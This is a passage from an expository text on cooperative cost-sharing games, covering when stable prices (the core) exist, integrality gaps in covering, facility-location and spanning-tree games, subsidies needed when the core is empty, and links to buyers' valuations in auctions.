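The dual has a constraint for each listed set and none for other coalitions, but it allows exactly the same non-negative prices as the full list of stability constraints. Sabharwal (2005), in *Cost Sharing Schemes*, gives a short proof. If no coalition pays more than its cost, then the members of Aⱼ pay at most c(Aⱼ), which is at most dⱼ. Conversely, suppose y satisfies the dual constraints, and take the cheapest selection of sets that covers S. Every member of S is in at least one of the selected sets, and no price is negative, so

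y(S) ≤ Σ y(Aⱼ) ≤ Σ dⱼ = c(S),

where both sums run over the selected sets.

The most that the provider can collect without overcharging any coalition is therefore the fractional optimum. The recoverable fraction of the cost is the fractional optimum divided by the whole-number optimum. The integrality gap is the reciprocal of this fraction, so the core is non-empty exactly when the gap is 1, meaning that buying fractions of sets would save nothing. The core is then the set of optimal solutions to the dual. Requiring non-negative prices excludes no core prices, because covering costs are monotone.

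### Seven players and seven sets

Players 1 to 7 are the non-zero three-bit strings 001 to 111, read as binary numbers. Each string u also defines a set, which costs 1 and contains the players whose strings share a 1 with u in an odd number of places.

| String | Players in its set |
|---|---|
| 001 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 010 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 011 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 100 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 101 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
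| 110 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 111 | 1, 2, 4, 7 |

The sets for 001, 010 and 100 cover everyone, because every player's string has a 1 somewhere. Two sets are never enough, since any two share two players and so cover only six. Serving all seven therefore costs 3.

Each set has four members, and each player is in four sets. Taking a quarter of every set covers every player at a total cost of 7/4. Charging each player 1/4 also collects 7/4, and the members of each set pay exactly 1 in total. Because the two totals match, both the fractional cover and the prices are optimal. The provider can therefore recover at most 7/12 of the cost, about 58 per cent, so the core is empty.

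The incremental test also proves that the core is empty. For any player, two of the sets cover the other six, so each player adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the cost. Each of the seven would therefore have to pay at least 1, for a total of at least 7, but serving everyone costs only 3.

Eisenbrand and Bock (2011), in *Combinatorial Optimization*, prove the general version for strings of k bits. There are 2ᵏ − 1 players, the whole-number optimum is k, and the fractional optimum is 2 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is always below 2. With 20 bits, about a million players would pay just under a tenth of the cost. A rounding argument in the same exercise shows that the fraction of the cost they pay can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/log n.

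### Which covering games have a core

Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi proved the integrality-gap theorem for covering games and the corresponding profit games in *Optimization Games on Graphs* (1997). They published the work in 1999 as *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games*. The theorem turns a question about coalitions into one about integer programs, which researchers had already studied for many network problems.

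Suppose a museum posts guards at the junctions of its corridors, and each guard watches every corridor that meets there. The players are the corridors, and the cost is the smallest number of guards needed to watch them. This number is hard to compute for a large museum, but Deng and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can test whether the core is non-empty. The core is non-empty exactly when the number of guards equals the size of the largest collection of corridors in which no two meet. In that case, charging 1 to each corridor in such a collection and nothing to the others is stable, because no guard watches two corridors in the collection. Three corridors that form a triangle need 2 guards, but the largest such collection contains only 1 corridor, so the core is empty.

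Exam timetables are harder to handle. The players are exams, two exams conflict if some student takes both, and the cost is the number of time slots needed. Finding that number is the graph colouring problem, in which linked points must have different colours. Suppose five exams form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours. They need three slots, because no slot can hold more than two of them. A price of 1/2 per exam recovers only 5/2, which is also the fractional optimum, so the core is empty. Deng and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether the core of a colouring game is empty. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

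They also show that a colouring game is totally balanced exactly when its graph is perfect, meaning that every part of the graph needs only as many colours as its largest group of mutually conflicting points. For exams, charging 1 to each exam in the whole graph's largest such group gives stable prices. *Cores of Games via Total Dual Integrality* (2022) proves that dual solutions give the whole core in two further games on perfect graphs.

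### Placing facilities

In a facility-location game, each customer needs a connection to an open facility, and the total cost is the cost of opening facilities plus the cost of connecting customers. This is a covering game in which each listed set consists of one facility and a group of customers it might serve. Goemans and Skutella (2000), in *Cooperative Facility Location Games*, prove that the core is non-empty exactly when the standard linear relaxation, which lets facilities open fractionally and customers split their connections, has no integrality gap.

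In one of their examples, three customers and three facilities alternate around a ring, with a distance of 1 between neighbours. Opening a facility costs 2, and a connection costs its distance. The cheapest plan costs 7, for example by opening two facilities and connecting each customer to an open one next to it. If facilities could be half-opened, half-opening all three would cost 3 and the connections another 3, for a total of 6. Any two customers could share the facility between them for 4, so in a core allocation each pair pays at most 4. Adding up the three pairs counts each customer twice, so all three customers together pay at most 6. This doesn't cover the cost of 7, so the core is empty.

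If the road between one customer and a neighbouring facility closes, the ring becomes a line. Serving everyone still costs 7, but the closure makes stable prices possible. The two customers who could have shared that facility for 4 now cost 6 to serve together. If each of them pays 3 and the third customer pays 1, no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone.

Goemans and Skutella prove that stable prices always exist when the facilities lie on a line and each customer's connection cost never falls with distance in either direction. Their proof converts a fractional plan into a whole-number plan that costs no more. They give each facility a segment whose length is the fraction of it that is open, so a facility that is 30 per cent open gets a segment of length 0.3. They lay the segments end to end in the order of the facilities, choose a random starting point θ between 0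 and 1, and open every facility whose segment contains one of the points θ, θ + 1, θ + 2 and so on. They can arrange for each customer to use one continuous stretch of length 1, which contains exactly one of these points, so each customer gets exactly one facility. Each facility opens, and each connection is made, with probability equal to its fraction in the original plan. The average cost therefore equals the cost of the fractional plan, and some choice of θ costs no more.

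On the ring, the three facilities are each half open, and these fractions add up to 3/2, so the points don't line up after a full circuit. The proof also works for a ring if the fractions add up to a whole number. Stable prices also exist on any tree-shaped road network where connection costs never fall as distance increases.

The theorem depends on using the right relaxation. Suppose two customers live beside a free facility that has room for one of them, and a connection to another facility costs 1. Serving both costs 1, but either could use the nearby facility for nothing if the other weren't there, so neither will pay. A relaxation that lets the nearby facility open twice has an optimum of 0 and correctly shows that the core is empty. If we add the realistic limit that it can open only once, the optimum rises to 1, which matches the cost of serving both, so the gap disappears even though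 the core is still empty.

### Sets whose costs interact

So far, the cost of a selection has been the sum of the costs of its sets. In January 2026, *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* extended the theorem to selections whose costs interact. For cost games, a selection must cost at least as much as its sets would cost separately, as when two services compete for the same road. The relaxation ignores the interaction and uses each set's separate cost. The core is non-empty exactly when the true cost of serving N equals the optimum of this relaxation, and the dual solutions again give the whole core.

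A whole-number solution to the relaxation is no longer enough. Suppose that serving either of two customers alone costs 1, but serving both costs 3 because congestion adds 1. The relaxation has a whole-number solution that costs 2, but neither customer will pay more than 1, so their payments cannot cover the true cost. The paper's theorem does not cover volume discounts, where several sets cost less together than separately. Prices that satisfy the constraint for each set could then overcharge a coalition that buys several sets.

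### Spanning trees

A spanning tree is a network that connects everyone without any loops. Suppose three houses want a cable connection to an exchange. Houses 1 and 3 are each 2 units from the exchange, and house 2 is 3 units from it. House 2 is 1 unit from each of the other houses, which are 2 units apart. Cable costs 1 per unit, and a coalition builds the cheapest tree that connects its own members to the exchange.

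| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

These costs aren't submodular, because adding house 3 to house 2 costs nothing, while adding it to houses 1 and 2 costs 1. If we charge the houses in the order 2, 1, 3, they pay 3, 0 and 1. Houses 2 and 3 then pay 4, although they could connect on their own for 3.

Bird's rule gives stable prices in every spanning-tree game. It takes the cheapest tree that connects everyone to the source and charges each player for the first cable on that player's path to the source. Here the tree runs from the exchange through houses 1, 2 and 3 in turn, so the prices are 2, 1 and 1.

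To prove that the rule works, take any coalition S and the cheapest tree for its members alone. Add the cable that each outsider pays for under Bird's rule. Following these cables from any outsider leads towards the source and eventually reaches either a member of S or the source itself, so the combined network connects everyone. It costs c(S) plus what the outsiders pay, and it can't be cheaper than c(N). Hence

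c(S) + y(N∖S) ≥ c(N) = y(S) + y(N∖S),

and y(S) ≤ c(S).

Owen's method also works for spanning trees, even though a tree can't include a fraction of a cable. *On the core of network synthesis games* (1991) formulates the problem as a linear production game of manageable size, so a single linear program gives core prices. *An Efficient Characterization of Submodular Spanning Tree Games* (2019) addresses the narrower question of which networks have submodular costs. In those networks, adding customers in any order and charging each one the cost they add gives core prices.

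### Searching for an overcharged coalition

The separation problem is to find a coalition that pays more than its cost, or to show that none exists. A fast algorithm for this problem also gives a practical way to find prices. We solve the linear program with the constraints for only a few coalitions, look for a coalition that pays more than its cost at the resulting prices, add its constraint, and repeat.

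On the ring of facilities, for example, we can start with the constraints for the three single customers. Each costs 3 alone, so the first solution charges each of them 3. To test these prices, we take each facility and add up how much each customer's price exceeds their connection cost, ignoring anyone whose price is lower. If the total is more than the cost of opening the facility, those customers are paying too much. Each facility has two neighbours who pay 3 and would cost 1 to connect, so the total is 4, which is more than the opening cost of 2. After we add the constraints for the three pairs, the solution charges everyone 2. The total at each facility is then 2, which equals the opening cost, so the search ends.

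This test needs one pass through the customers for each facility, even though any facility could serve any group of them. Goemans and Skutella use a general result about the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, to show that whenever such a test is fast, the whole program can be solved quickly. Submodular costs also have a fast test, because c(S) − y(S) is itself submodular and fast algorithms can find the coalition that minimises it.

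The search is hard for spanning trees. *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop, 2026) describes it as looking for a tree that contains the source and whose players pay more in total than its cables cost. A player with a price of zero adds nothing to the total but may provide a useful shortcut. Deciding which of these players to include is the Steiner tree problem, a well-known hard problem in network design. Faigle and colleagues had already shown that checking whether prices are in the core is coNP-hard, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Dvořák and colleagues show that the check remains hard even if no point in the network has more than three connections.

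Checking whether any coalition is overcharged is manageable in some cases. The running time can grow exponentially in the number of players with non-zero prices but only polynomially in the size of the network, so a thousand houses are feasible if only ten of them pay. If the available cables form a tree, we can work from its ends towards the source. When an end player pays more than their cable costs, we add the surplus to the next player's price, and otherwise we discard the end player. An overcharged coalition exists if any surplus reaches the source.

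A related problem is to find how much the cost of serving everyone could rise before the core became empty, with the costs of all smaller coalitions fixed. For the three towns, the answer was 15. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) proves that no fast algorithm can solve this problem for spanning-tree games unless P = NP, even when costs are monotone.

Facility location is hard for a different reason. We can quickly check whether prices overcharge a coalition, but c(N) is hard to compute, so it is hard to check whether the prices cover it. Goemans and Skutella turn any logical formula of a standard kind into a facility-location game whose fractional optimum is easy to calculate. The whole-number optimum equals the fractional one exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete to decide. If we already know that the core is non-empty, c(N) is easy to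 compute because it must equal the fractional optimum.

| Game | Is there a core? | Finding stable prices | Checking proposed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular costs | Always | Fast | Fast |
| Spanning tree | Always | Fast | coNP-hard |
| Guards at junctions | Fast to decide | Fast if they exist | Fast |
| Facility location | NP-complete to decide | Fast if we know they exist | NP-complete, but fast if we know a core exists |
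| Exam timetable | NP-complete to decide | NP-hard | NP-complete |

Camacho (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, writes that deciding whether a core exists, or finding a single point in it, is NP-hard for most cooperative games. Whether this is true of most games depends on which games we count. Of the nine graph games that Deng and colleagues list, only colouring is hard in this sense.

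### Costs known only from samples

All these methods assume that we can calculate the cost of any coalition we choose. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, give an example where we can't. A phone's apps share components such as the GPS receiver, and we want to divide the battery use among them. The phone records its power use only for combinations of apps that happen to be running.

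In their model, we know c(N) and the costs of some coalitions drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The method is to find any prices that add up to c(N) and don't overcharge a sampled coalition, using a linear program with one constraint per sample. Such prices exist whenever the core is non-empty. With probability at least 1 − Δ, they also leave at most a fraction δ of new random coalitions overcharged, provided that the number of samples is of the order of

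(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ².

The number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of players, n, because a price list has only n adjustable numbers. With enough samples, a price list is unlikely to fit them all and still fail often on new ones. If coalitions may overpay by a small percentage, the number of samples grows with log n instead of n, but it also grows with the square of the ratio of the highest coalition cost to the lowest.

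The guarantee covers coalitions drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and these may not include the coalitions most likely to leave. If every coalition of thirty players is equally likely, fewer than one sample in two million has two members or fewer, so the prices can meet the guarantee and still overcharge many pairs.

Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for all coalitions at once, even when costs are monotone and submodular. To see why, suppose 1,000 customers form ten groups of 100. Each customer costs 1 to serve, but one unknown group never costs more than 75 in total. A random coalition contains about 50 members of that group, and the chance that it contains more than 75 is less than one in a million, so the samples almost never show which group has the discount. Serving everyone costs 975, so some group must pay at least 97.5, and that may be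 the group that would cost only 75 to serve alone. With larger groups, the cap can be closer to half the group's size, and the discounted group may then pay nearly twice its cost.

Sampling still leaves a linear program to solve, and *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) notes that the program's size grows linearly with the number of samples. Noise in the observed values makes the problem harder, because a small error can move prices out of a thin core. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024) deals with noisy profits in strictly convex games, the profit counterpart of games with strictly submodular costs. If the core also has a large interior, the paper's algorithm finds a point in the core of the average game with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of players.

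## What can be recovered when no stable prices exist

When the core is empty, the maximum R that the provider can collect without overcharging any coalition is less than c(N). By duality, R equals the cost of the cheapest balanced collection.

Suppose an outsider contributes D towards c(N). The players then have to raise only c(N) − D, which they can do with stable prices exactly when c(N) − D ≤ R. The smallest subsidy that restores stability is therefore c(N) − R.

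| | Cost of serving all | Most the players will pay (R) | Smallest subsidy | Recoverable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three taxi riders | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Three towns, joint plant at 15.5 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Three hospitals | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 83% |

The hospital example comes from *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018). They call the smallest subsidy needed to make prices stable the cost of stability. An X-ray machine that can serve one or two hospitals costs 5 million dollars, and one that can serve all three costs 9 million. The mayor contributes 3 million and each hospital pays 2 million, but 1.5 million from the mayor would be enough, with each hospital paying 2.5 million.

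The mayor must pay the subsidy only if all three hospitals stay together. If each hospital received 0.5 million regardless of what it bought, the three would have to pay 7.5 million of their own money for the large machine, but any two could buy the small one for 4 million. The three pairs, each weighted by one half, would then cost 6 million in total. This is less than 7.5 million, so the core would still be empty.

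### A guarantee for subadditive costs

If serving everyone costs 1 and serving any smaller group is free, nobody will pay anything and R is zero. Subadditivity rules this out. When costs are monotone and subadditive, n players can always pay at least 1/Hₙ of the total, where

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

To prove this, we serve the players in batches. At each step we choose the coalition T that minimizes c(T) divided by the number of its members not yet served, and we charge each of those unserved members this minimum ratio. We continue until everyone has been served, and call the resulting charges p.

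These charges cover the whole cost. The charges set at each step add up to the cost of the coalition chosen at that step, and the chosen coalitions together contain every player, so p(N) ≥ c(N) by subadditivity.

The charges may be too high for some coalition S, but only by a limited factor. List the members of S in the order in which we serve them, and count back from the last. Just before we serve the kth from last, at least k members of S are still waiting, so choosing S itself would cost at most c(S)/k per new player. We always take the cheapest option, so this member pays at most c(S)/k. Adding up over all the members gives

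p(S) ≤ c(S)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/|S|) ≤ Hₙ c(S).

If we divide every charge by Hₙ, no coalition pays more than its cost, and the total is at least c(N)/Hₙ.

For three taxi riders, the greedy method charges the first two 1/2 each and the third 1. Dividing these prices by H₃ = 11/6 collects 12/11, or about 1.09. Dividing by the largest overcharge that actually occurs collects more. A pair that includes the third rider pays 3/2 for a taxi that costs 1, so dividing by 3/2 is enough, and this collects 4/3. The maximum that can be collected is 3/2. The greedy method gives a lower limit on this maximum but doesn't generally find the best prices.

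Hₙ grows slowly and is less than 1 + ln n for two or more players. Thirty players can pay at least a quarter of the cost, a thousand at least 13 per cent and a million at least 6.9 per cent.

A covering game often has a better guarantee, because we only need to check prices against the listed sets. If no set has more than d members, we can divide by H_d instead of Hₙ. When taxis seat two, d is 2 and H₂ is 3/2, so any number of riders can pay at least two-thirds of the total fare, even if only certain pairs are willing to share. Sabharwal gives the same fraction.

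Bachrach and colleagues show that every monotone subadditive cost function comes from a covering game. We simply list every coalition as a set at its own cost. Results about the integrality gap of covering problems are therefore also results about subsidies. *A Sharp Bound on the Ratio Between Optimal Integer and Fractional Covers* credits Johnson and Lovász with the limit 1 + ln d on this gap, and proves the best possible limit in terms of the number of sets, m:

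(1/m) ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋ ⌈(m + 1)/2⌉.

For three sets the limit is 4/3, which the taxi example reaches, and for five it is 9/5. So if five depots cost the same to open and together can serve a million customers, the customers can pay at least 5/9 of the cost, far more than the 7 per cent that the Hₙ bound guarantees.

The greedy proof also works for each smaller coalition S, so ĉ, the largest fractionally subadditive function below c, satisfies ĉ(S) ≥ c(S)/H_|S|. Every monotone subadditive function is therefore within a logarithmic factor of a fractionally subadditive one. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (2026) cites this kind of approximation as a reason fractionally subadditive functions matter in applications.

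### Why the loss can grow with the number of players

No better proof could remove the logarithm. To see this, we extend the seven-player game from strings of three bits to strings of k bits. As before, each non-zero string is a player and also labels a set. Each set costs 1 and contains the players whose strings share a 1 with its label in an odd number of places. With k = 2, there are three players and the sets are the three pairs, as in the taxi example.

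The players pay less than 2 in total, however large k is. Choose a label and a place where it has a 1. Changing a string's bit at that place turns an odd number of shared 1s into an even number, or the reverse. So exactly half of the 2ᵏ strings share an odd number of 1s with the label, and each set has 2ᵏ⁻¹ members. By symmetry, each player is in 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets. If every player pays 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, the members of each set pay exactly 1, and the total is

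(2ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

Taking the fraction 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of every set covers everybody for the same amount, so no stable prices collect more.

Serving everyone still costs k. As with three bits, the k sets whose labels contain a single 1 are enough. Suppose we choose only r sets, where r is less than k. Each of the 2ᵏ strings, including the one with only zeros, shares an odd or an even number of 1s with each of the r labels. There are only 2ʳ possible patterns of odd and even, so two different strings have the same pattern. The string with a 1 wherever those two differ and a 0 everywhere else is not all zeros, so it is a player. It shares an even number of 1s with all r labels, so none of the r sets serves it.

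Eisenbrand, Bock and Rothvoß (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms*, prove the last step with linear algebra. They use the fact that a system of fewer than k linear equations in k unknown bits, all with zero on the right-hand side, always has a non-zero solution.

| Bits | Players | Cost of serving all | Most they will pay | Recoverable fraction | Guarantee 1/Hₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 55% |
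| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | 58% | 39% |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 1.94 | 39% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 | 20% | 13% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1.999998 | 10% | 7% |

Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of players and adds 1 to the cost, but adds almost nothing to the total they will pay. Bachrach and colleagues cite other covering problems in which the recoverable fraction comes close to 1/(ln n + 1), so even the constant in the guarantee can't be improved for large n.

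### Costs that depend only on the size of the group

The loss is much smaller when only the number of players matters. Let cₖ be the cost of serving k players. The best stable prices charge everyone the lowest average cost of any group size, so

R = n × the minimum of cₖ/k.

No group of k pays more than cₖ at these prices, and the earlier averaging argument for such costs shows that no other stable prices collect more.

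Bachrach and colleagues prove that if these costs are also subadditive, the players can pay at least n/(2(n − 1)) of the total, which is more than half. Suppose the lowest average cost is at size k. We can serve everyone with ⌈n/k⌉ groups of that size, overlapping if necessary, so the total cost is at most ⌈n/k⌉cₖ. The players pay (n/k)cₖ. The fraction they pay is lowest when k = n − 1, because one leftover player then requires a second group. They pay exactly this minimum when every group smaller than N costs 1 and N costs 2.

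| Cost function | Lowest possible recoverable fraction |
|---|---|
| Any non-negative costs | 0 |
| Monotone and subadditive | About 1/(ln n + 1) |
| Subadditive and dependent only on group size | n/(2(n − 1)) |
| Monotone and fractionally subadditive | 1 |

These fractions change when we count savings instead of costs, but the subsidy doesn't. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, every pair costs 10 and all three players together cost 17. Whether a single player costs 10 or 7, the three will pay 15 in total, so the subsidy is 2. If a single player costs 10, the three save 13 together and need 15 to be satisfied, which is 15 per cent more. If a single player costs 7, they save 4 and need 6, which is 50 per cent more.

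### Prices that never rise when others join

A provider may also want to promise that no player's price will rise when somebody else joins. This can mean collecting less even when every coalition has stable prices, as in the shared-desk example. Suppose there are n morning workers and n evening workers. A group of one worker from either shift and all n from the other needs n desks. The lone worker pays at most 1. Each of the others pays at most what they would if they and the lone worker were the only two there, sharing a desk. That desk costs 1, so this price averages at most 1/2 over all such pairs and both choices of the lone worker's shift. So some such group pays at most 1 + n/2 towards its n desks.

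So no scheme of this kind can guarantee much more than half the cost, though charging every worker 1/2 recovers at least half from every group. Sabharwal gives the proof for an equivalent game on a network and also shows that the limit for facility location is one-third when distances obey the triangle inequality.

The loss is greater in the museum guard example. Without the promise, the museum can always recover at least half the cost. It keeps picking corridors that don't meet any already picked until none are left, then charges each picked corridor 1. Guards at both ends of these corridors would watch the whole museum, so the cheapest plan costs at most twice what the museum collects. With the promise, the fraction recovered can fall in proportion to 1/k^(1/3) for k corridors, according to *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*. The same paper describes a greedy mechanism by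 Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani that works without the promise. It recovers at least 1/Hₖ of the cost in every covering game, overcharges no coalition, and gives players no reason to lie about what the service is worth to them.

### Subsidies, exit charges and altered costs

A provider without a subsidy can accept the loss. *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design via Random Sampling* (2011) uses the term α-approximate core for the price lists that collect at least a fraction α of c(N) and charge no group more than its own cost. Alternatively, the provider can charge the players the full cost and add a charge for leaving. This exit charge can be a percentage of the departing group's own cost, an amount for each departing member (the weak ε-core) or a flat amount for the group (the strong ε-core). The least core is the set of price lists that are stable under the smallest flat charge for which any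 stable price list exists.

*Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* shows that the smallest subsidy determines both the percentage charge and the charge per member. Let D = c(N) − R be this subsidy. If we start with stable prices that collect R and add D/n to each, the total is c(N), and a charge of D/n per departing member is just enough to keep every group in. If we instead multiply the prices by c(N)/R, the percentage charge needed is D/R. Both steps can be reversed, so no smaller charge of either kind would keep every group in.

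The flat charge is a different problem. For the four people who hire vans at a total cost of 2, including the cellist who needs two seats, the remedies lead to different prices:

| Remedy | Size | Cellist pays | Each of the others pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or outside subsidy | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Charge per departing member | 1/12 | 3/4 | 5/12 |
| Percentage surcharge | 20% | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Flat charge (least core) | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
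| Nearest costs with a core | Three costs rise by 1/7 and one by 2/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

Nobody pays an effective exit charge, because nobody leaves. But the provider needs the power to impose it, and some players then pay more than their service would cost elsewhere. In the least core, the cellist and one other person together pay 6/5 for a journey they could make in a van that costs 1.

A flat charge of (n − 1)D/n is always enough, because no departing group has more than n − 1 members. The subsidy D is therefore at least n/(n − 1) times the smallest sufficient flat charge. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in superadditive profit games the subsidy is at most √n times that charge, and the same bound holds for subadditive cost games when costs are restated as savings. In the van example, where n = 4, the subsidy is 5/3 times the charge, which lies between the bounds of 4/3 and 2.

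A provider can also combine a subsidy with an exit charge. With three taxi riders, a flat exit charge of 0.1 reduces the subsidy needed from 0.5 to 0.35, and a charge of 1/3 eliminates it. Liu, Qi and Xu studied this trade-off in 2018.

The subsidy can be much easier to compute than the flat charge. If the cost of adding a player never falls as the coalition grows, the most we can collect is the sum of what each player would cost alone, because the constraints on single players imply all the others. For these same games, finding the smallest flat charge is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a factor better than 17/16.

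### The nearest game with a core

Garcia-Segador and colleagues propose altering the stated values of the coalitions as little as possible until the core is non-empty. They keep the value of N fixed and minimise the sum of the squared changes, with optional weights for coalitions whose values matter more. Translated from profits to costs, their results show that the method never lowers a cost. If y is a stable price list for the new costs c*, then for every coalition S smaller than N

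c*(S) = the larger of c(S) and y(S).

We can look for prices instead of costs. Among all price lists that collect c(N), we want the one with the smallest sum of squared overcharges. The least core instead minimises the largest overcharge.

This leaves n variables and one constraint, but we don't know in advance which coalitions will pay more than their cost. The algorithm starts by assuming that all of them will and solves a system of n linear equations for the prices. It then keeps only the coalitions that pay at least their cost at those prices, solves again, and stops when the list of coalitions no longer changes. It solves games with 20 players in a few seconds, whereas solving the full quadratic program took almost three minutes for 12.

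In simulations, the altered game has just one stable price list more often as the number of players, n, grows. Garcia-Segador and colleagues partly explain this by proving that the share of minimal balanced collections with exactly n coalitions tends to 1, and that a game on the corresponding side of the cone has a single-point core, meaning just one stable price list. To conclude that the altered game almost always has a single-point core, they need a further assumption about how evenly games fall on the different parts of the boundary.

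The main example shows a limit of the method. Four companies can earn 100 together, but company 1 can earn 32 alone and the other three can earn 88 together. Satisfying both would take 120. The method lowers seven of the values, including company 1's from 32 to 22.26 and that of the other three from 88 to 77.74. The only stable division then gives the companies 22.26, 32.64, 29.89 and 15.21. A flat exit charge would have to be 10.

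Company 1 can still earn 32 by leaving, whatever values the revised table contains. The method therefore gives a reasoned compromise but does not remove any company's incentive to leave. It is easier to defend when the original values are uncertain, as they are here because they come from a market study.

### Collecting more than the cost

A version of the linear program for R is also useful when the core is non-empty. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* drops budget balance and maximizes the players' total payment, subject to the constraints for all coalitions smaller than N. The result can be used to find the highest tax on a joint service that would not drive any group away. The three towns pay 14 for their plant and would pay up to 15, so the tax could be 1. When the core is empty, the maximum is R, because the constraint for N makes no difference.

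If costs are monotone, the players can't pay much more than c(N). Adding up the constraints for the n groups that each leave out one player gives

(n − 1) y(N) ≤ n c(N),

so the total is at most n/(n − 1) times the cost. Three players reach this limit if every coalition costs 1, since they will then pay 1/2 each.

Without monotonicity, there is no limit to how much the houses can be charged above the cost of connecting them. Suppose free cables run from an exchange to house 1, from house 1 to house 2, and from house 2 to house 3, and every other cable costs k. Connecting all three houses is free, but any smaller group that includes house 3 needs a cable that costs k, so house 3 will pay k, however large k is.

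For the three houses in the earlier example, whose cheapest network costs 4, the maximum total is 5. The pairs cost 3, 4 and 3. Each house belongs to two pairs, so weighting each pair by one half counts every house once and limits the total to (3 + 4 + 3)/2 = 5. Prices of 2, 1 and 2 reach this limit.

Finding this maximum is hard for large spanning-tree games, although Bird's rule finds core prices quickly. Bird's rule needs only the cheapest tree connecting everyone, whose cost is the total to collect. To find the maximum, we have to know which smaller coalitions would leave first as the total rises, and we can't learn that from this tree.

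The proof of hardness uses a result by Faigle, Kern and Paulusma, who showed that it is NP-hard to find the largest discount that the provider can give every smaller coalition, relative to its own cost, while still collecting c(N). Finding the maximum and finding this discount differ only by scaling, so a fast method for the first would give a fast method for the second. In the example, multiplying the prices of 2, 1 and 2 by 4/5 collects exactly 4 and gives every smaller coalition a discount of at least 20 per cent.

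With submodular costs, the maximum is easy to find, because we can quickly test whether prices overcharge a smaller coalition even if they collect more than c(N). For each player, we lower only that player's price until the total is at most c(N), then run the usual test. If a smaller coalition S pays too much, lowering the price of a player outside S doesn't change what S pays, so one of the n tests will detect the overcharge.

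For spanning trees, the paper gives a fast algorithm that collects at least half of the maximum when prices must be non-negative. It builds the network outwards from the exchange, always adding the house that is cheapest to connect, and charges every house but the last by Bird's rule. The last house pays as much as it can without overcharging any group of n − 1 houses that includes it. In the example, houses 1 and 2 pay 2 and 1. Charging house 3 more than 2 would overcharge both the pair of houses 1 and 3 and the pair of houses 2 and 3, so the algorithm charges it 2 and collects the maximum of 5.

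The algorithm always collects at least half of what the best prices would. Under the algorithm, all the houses except the last together pay exactly their own cost, so they can't pay more under the best prices. The last house belongs to some group of n − 1 houses that also pays exactly its cost under the algorithm, and under the best prices this house alone can't pay more than that group's cost. The algorithm collects at least as much as either group's cost, and the two costs add up to at least the maximum.

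The algorithm can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose a cable from the exchange to any of three houses, A, B and C, costs 1, a cable from A to either of the others costs almost nothing, and a cable between B and C costs 1. If the algorithm starts with A, it charges A a price of 1 and the others almost nothing, for a total of about 1. Charging B and C 1 each and A nothing would collect 2. If prices may be negative, the algorithm may collect nothing even when a positive total is possible, and the paper leaves open whether any fast method has a guarantee in that case.

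## Reading a buyer's valuation as a cost function

The theorem's proofs require a number for every set of players. This number can be a cost or the amount a buyer would pay for a bundle of items. In the second case, the items take the place of the players, and the buyer's valuation w assigns a value w(S) to each bundle S.

| Cost sharing | A buyer's valuation |
|---|---|
| Player | Item |
| Coalition S | Bundle S |
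| Cost c(S) | Value w(S) |
| Stable non-negative prices for S | Supporting prices for S |
| Fractional cover of S | Lottery over bundles |

Lehmann and colleagues assume that the empty bundle has zero value and that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value, because the buyer can throw the extra item away. Valuations are therefore monotone, and the complications that arose with non-monotone costs disappear.

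### Supporting prices

Supporting prices for a bundle S divide its value among its items without charging any part more than that part is worth. They are non-negative prices yⱼ that satisfy

- y(S) = w(S), and
- y(T) ≤ w(T) for every part T of S.

Suppose a collector can buy four plates: a red round one, a red square one, a blue round one and a blue square one. The collector will display plates of only one colour and values each displayed plate at 1. A bundle is therefore worth the larger of its number of red plates and its number of blue plates. Nisan calls this a monochromatic valuation in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*. The valuation is the same as the shared-desk cost function, with colours in place of shifts.

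As with the desks, an item's price depends on what else is in the bundle. A blue plate has a supporting price of 0 in a bundle with two red plates, but 1 in a bundle with one red plate and another blue one.

The equivalence theorem for monotone costs implies that every bundle has supporting prices exactly when the valuation is fractionally subadditive, or equivalently, when it is a maximum of non-negative additive functions. Having supporting prices for every bundle is often more important in auctions than in cost sharing, because a buyer rarely knows which items it will win.

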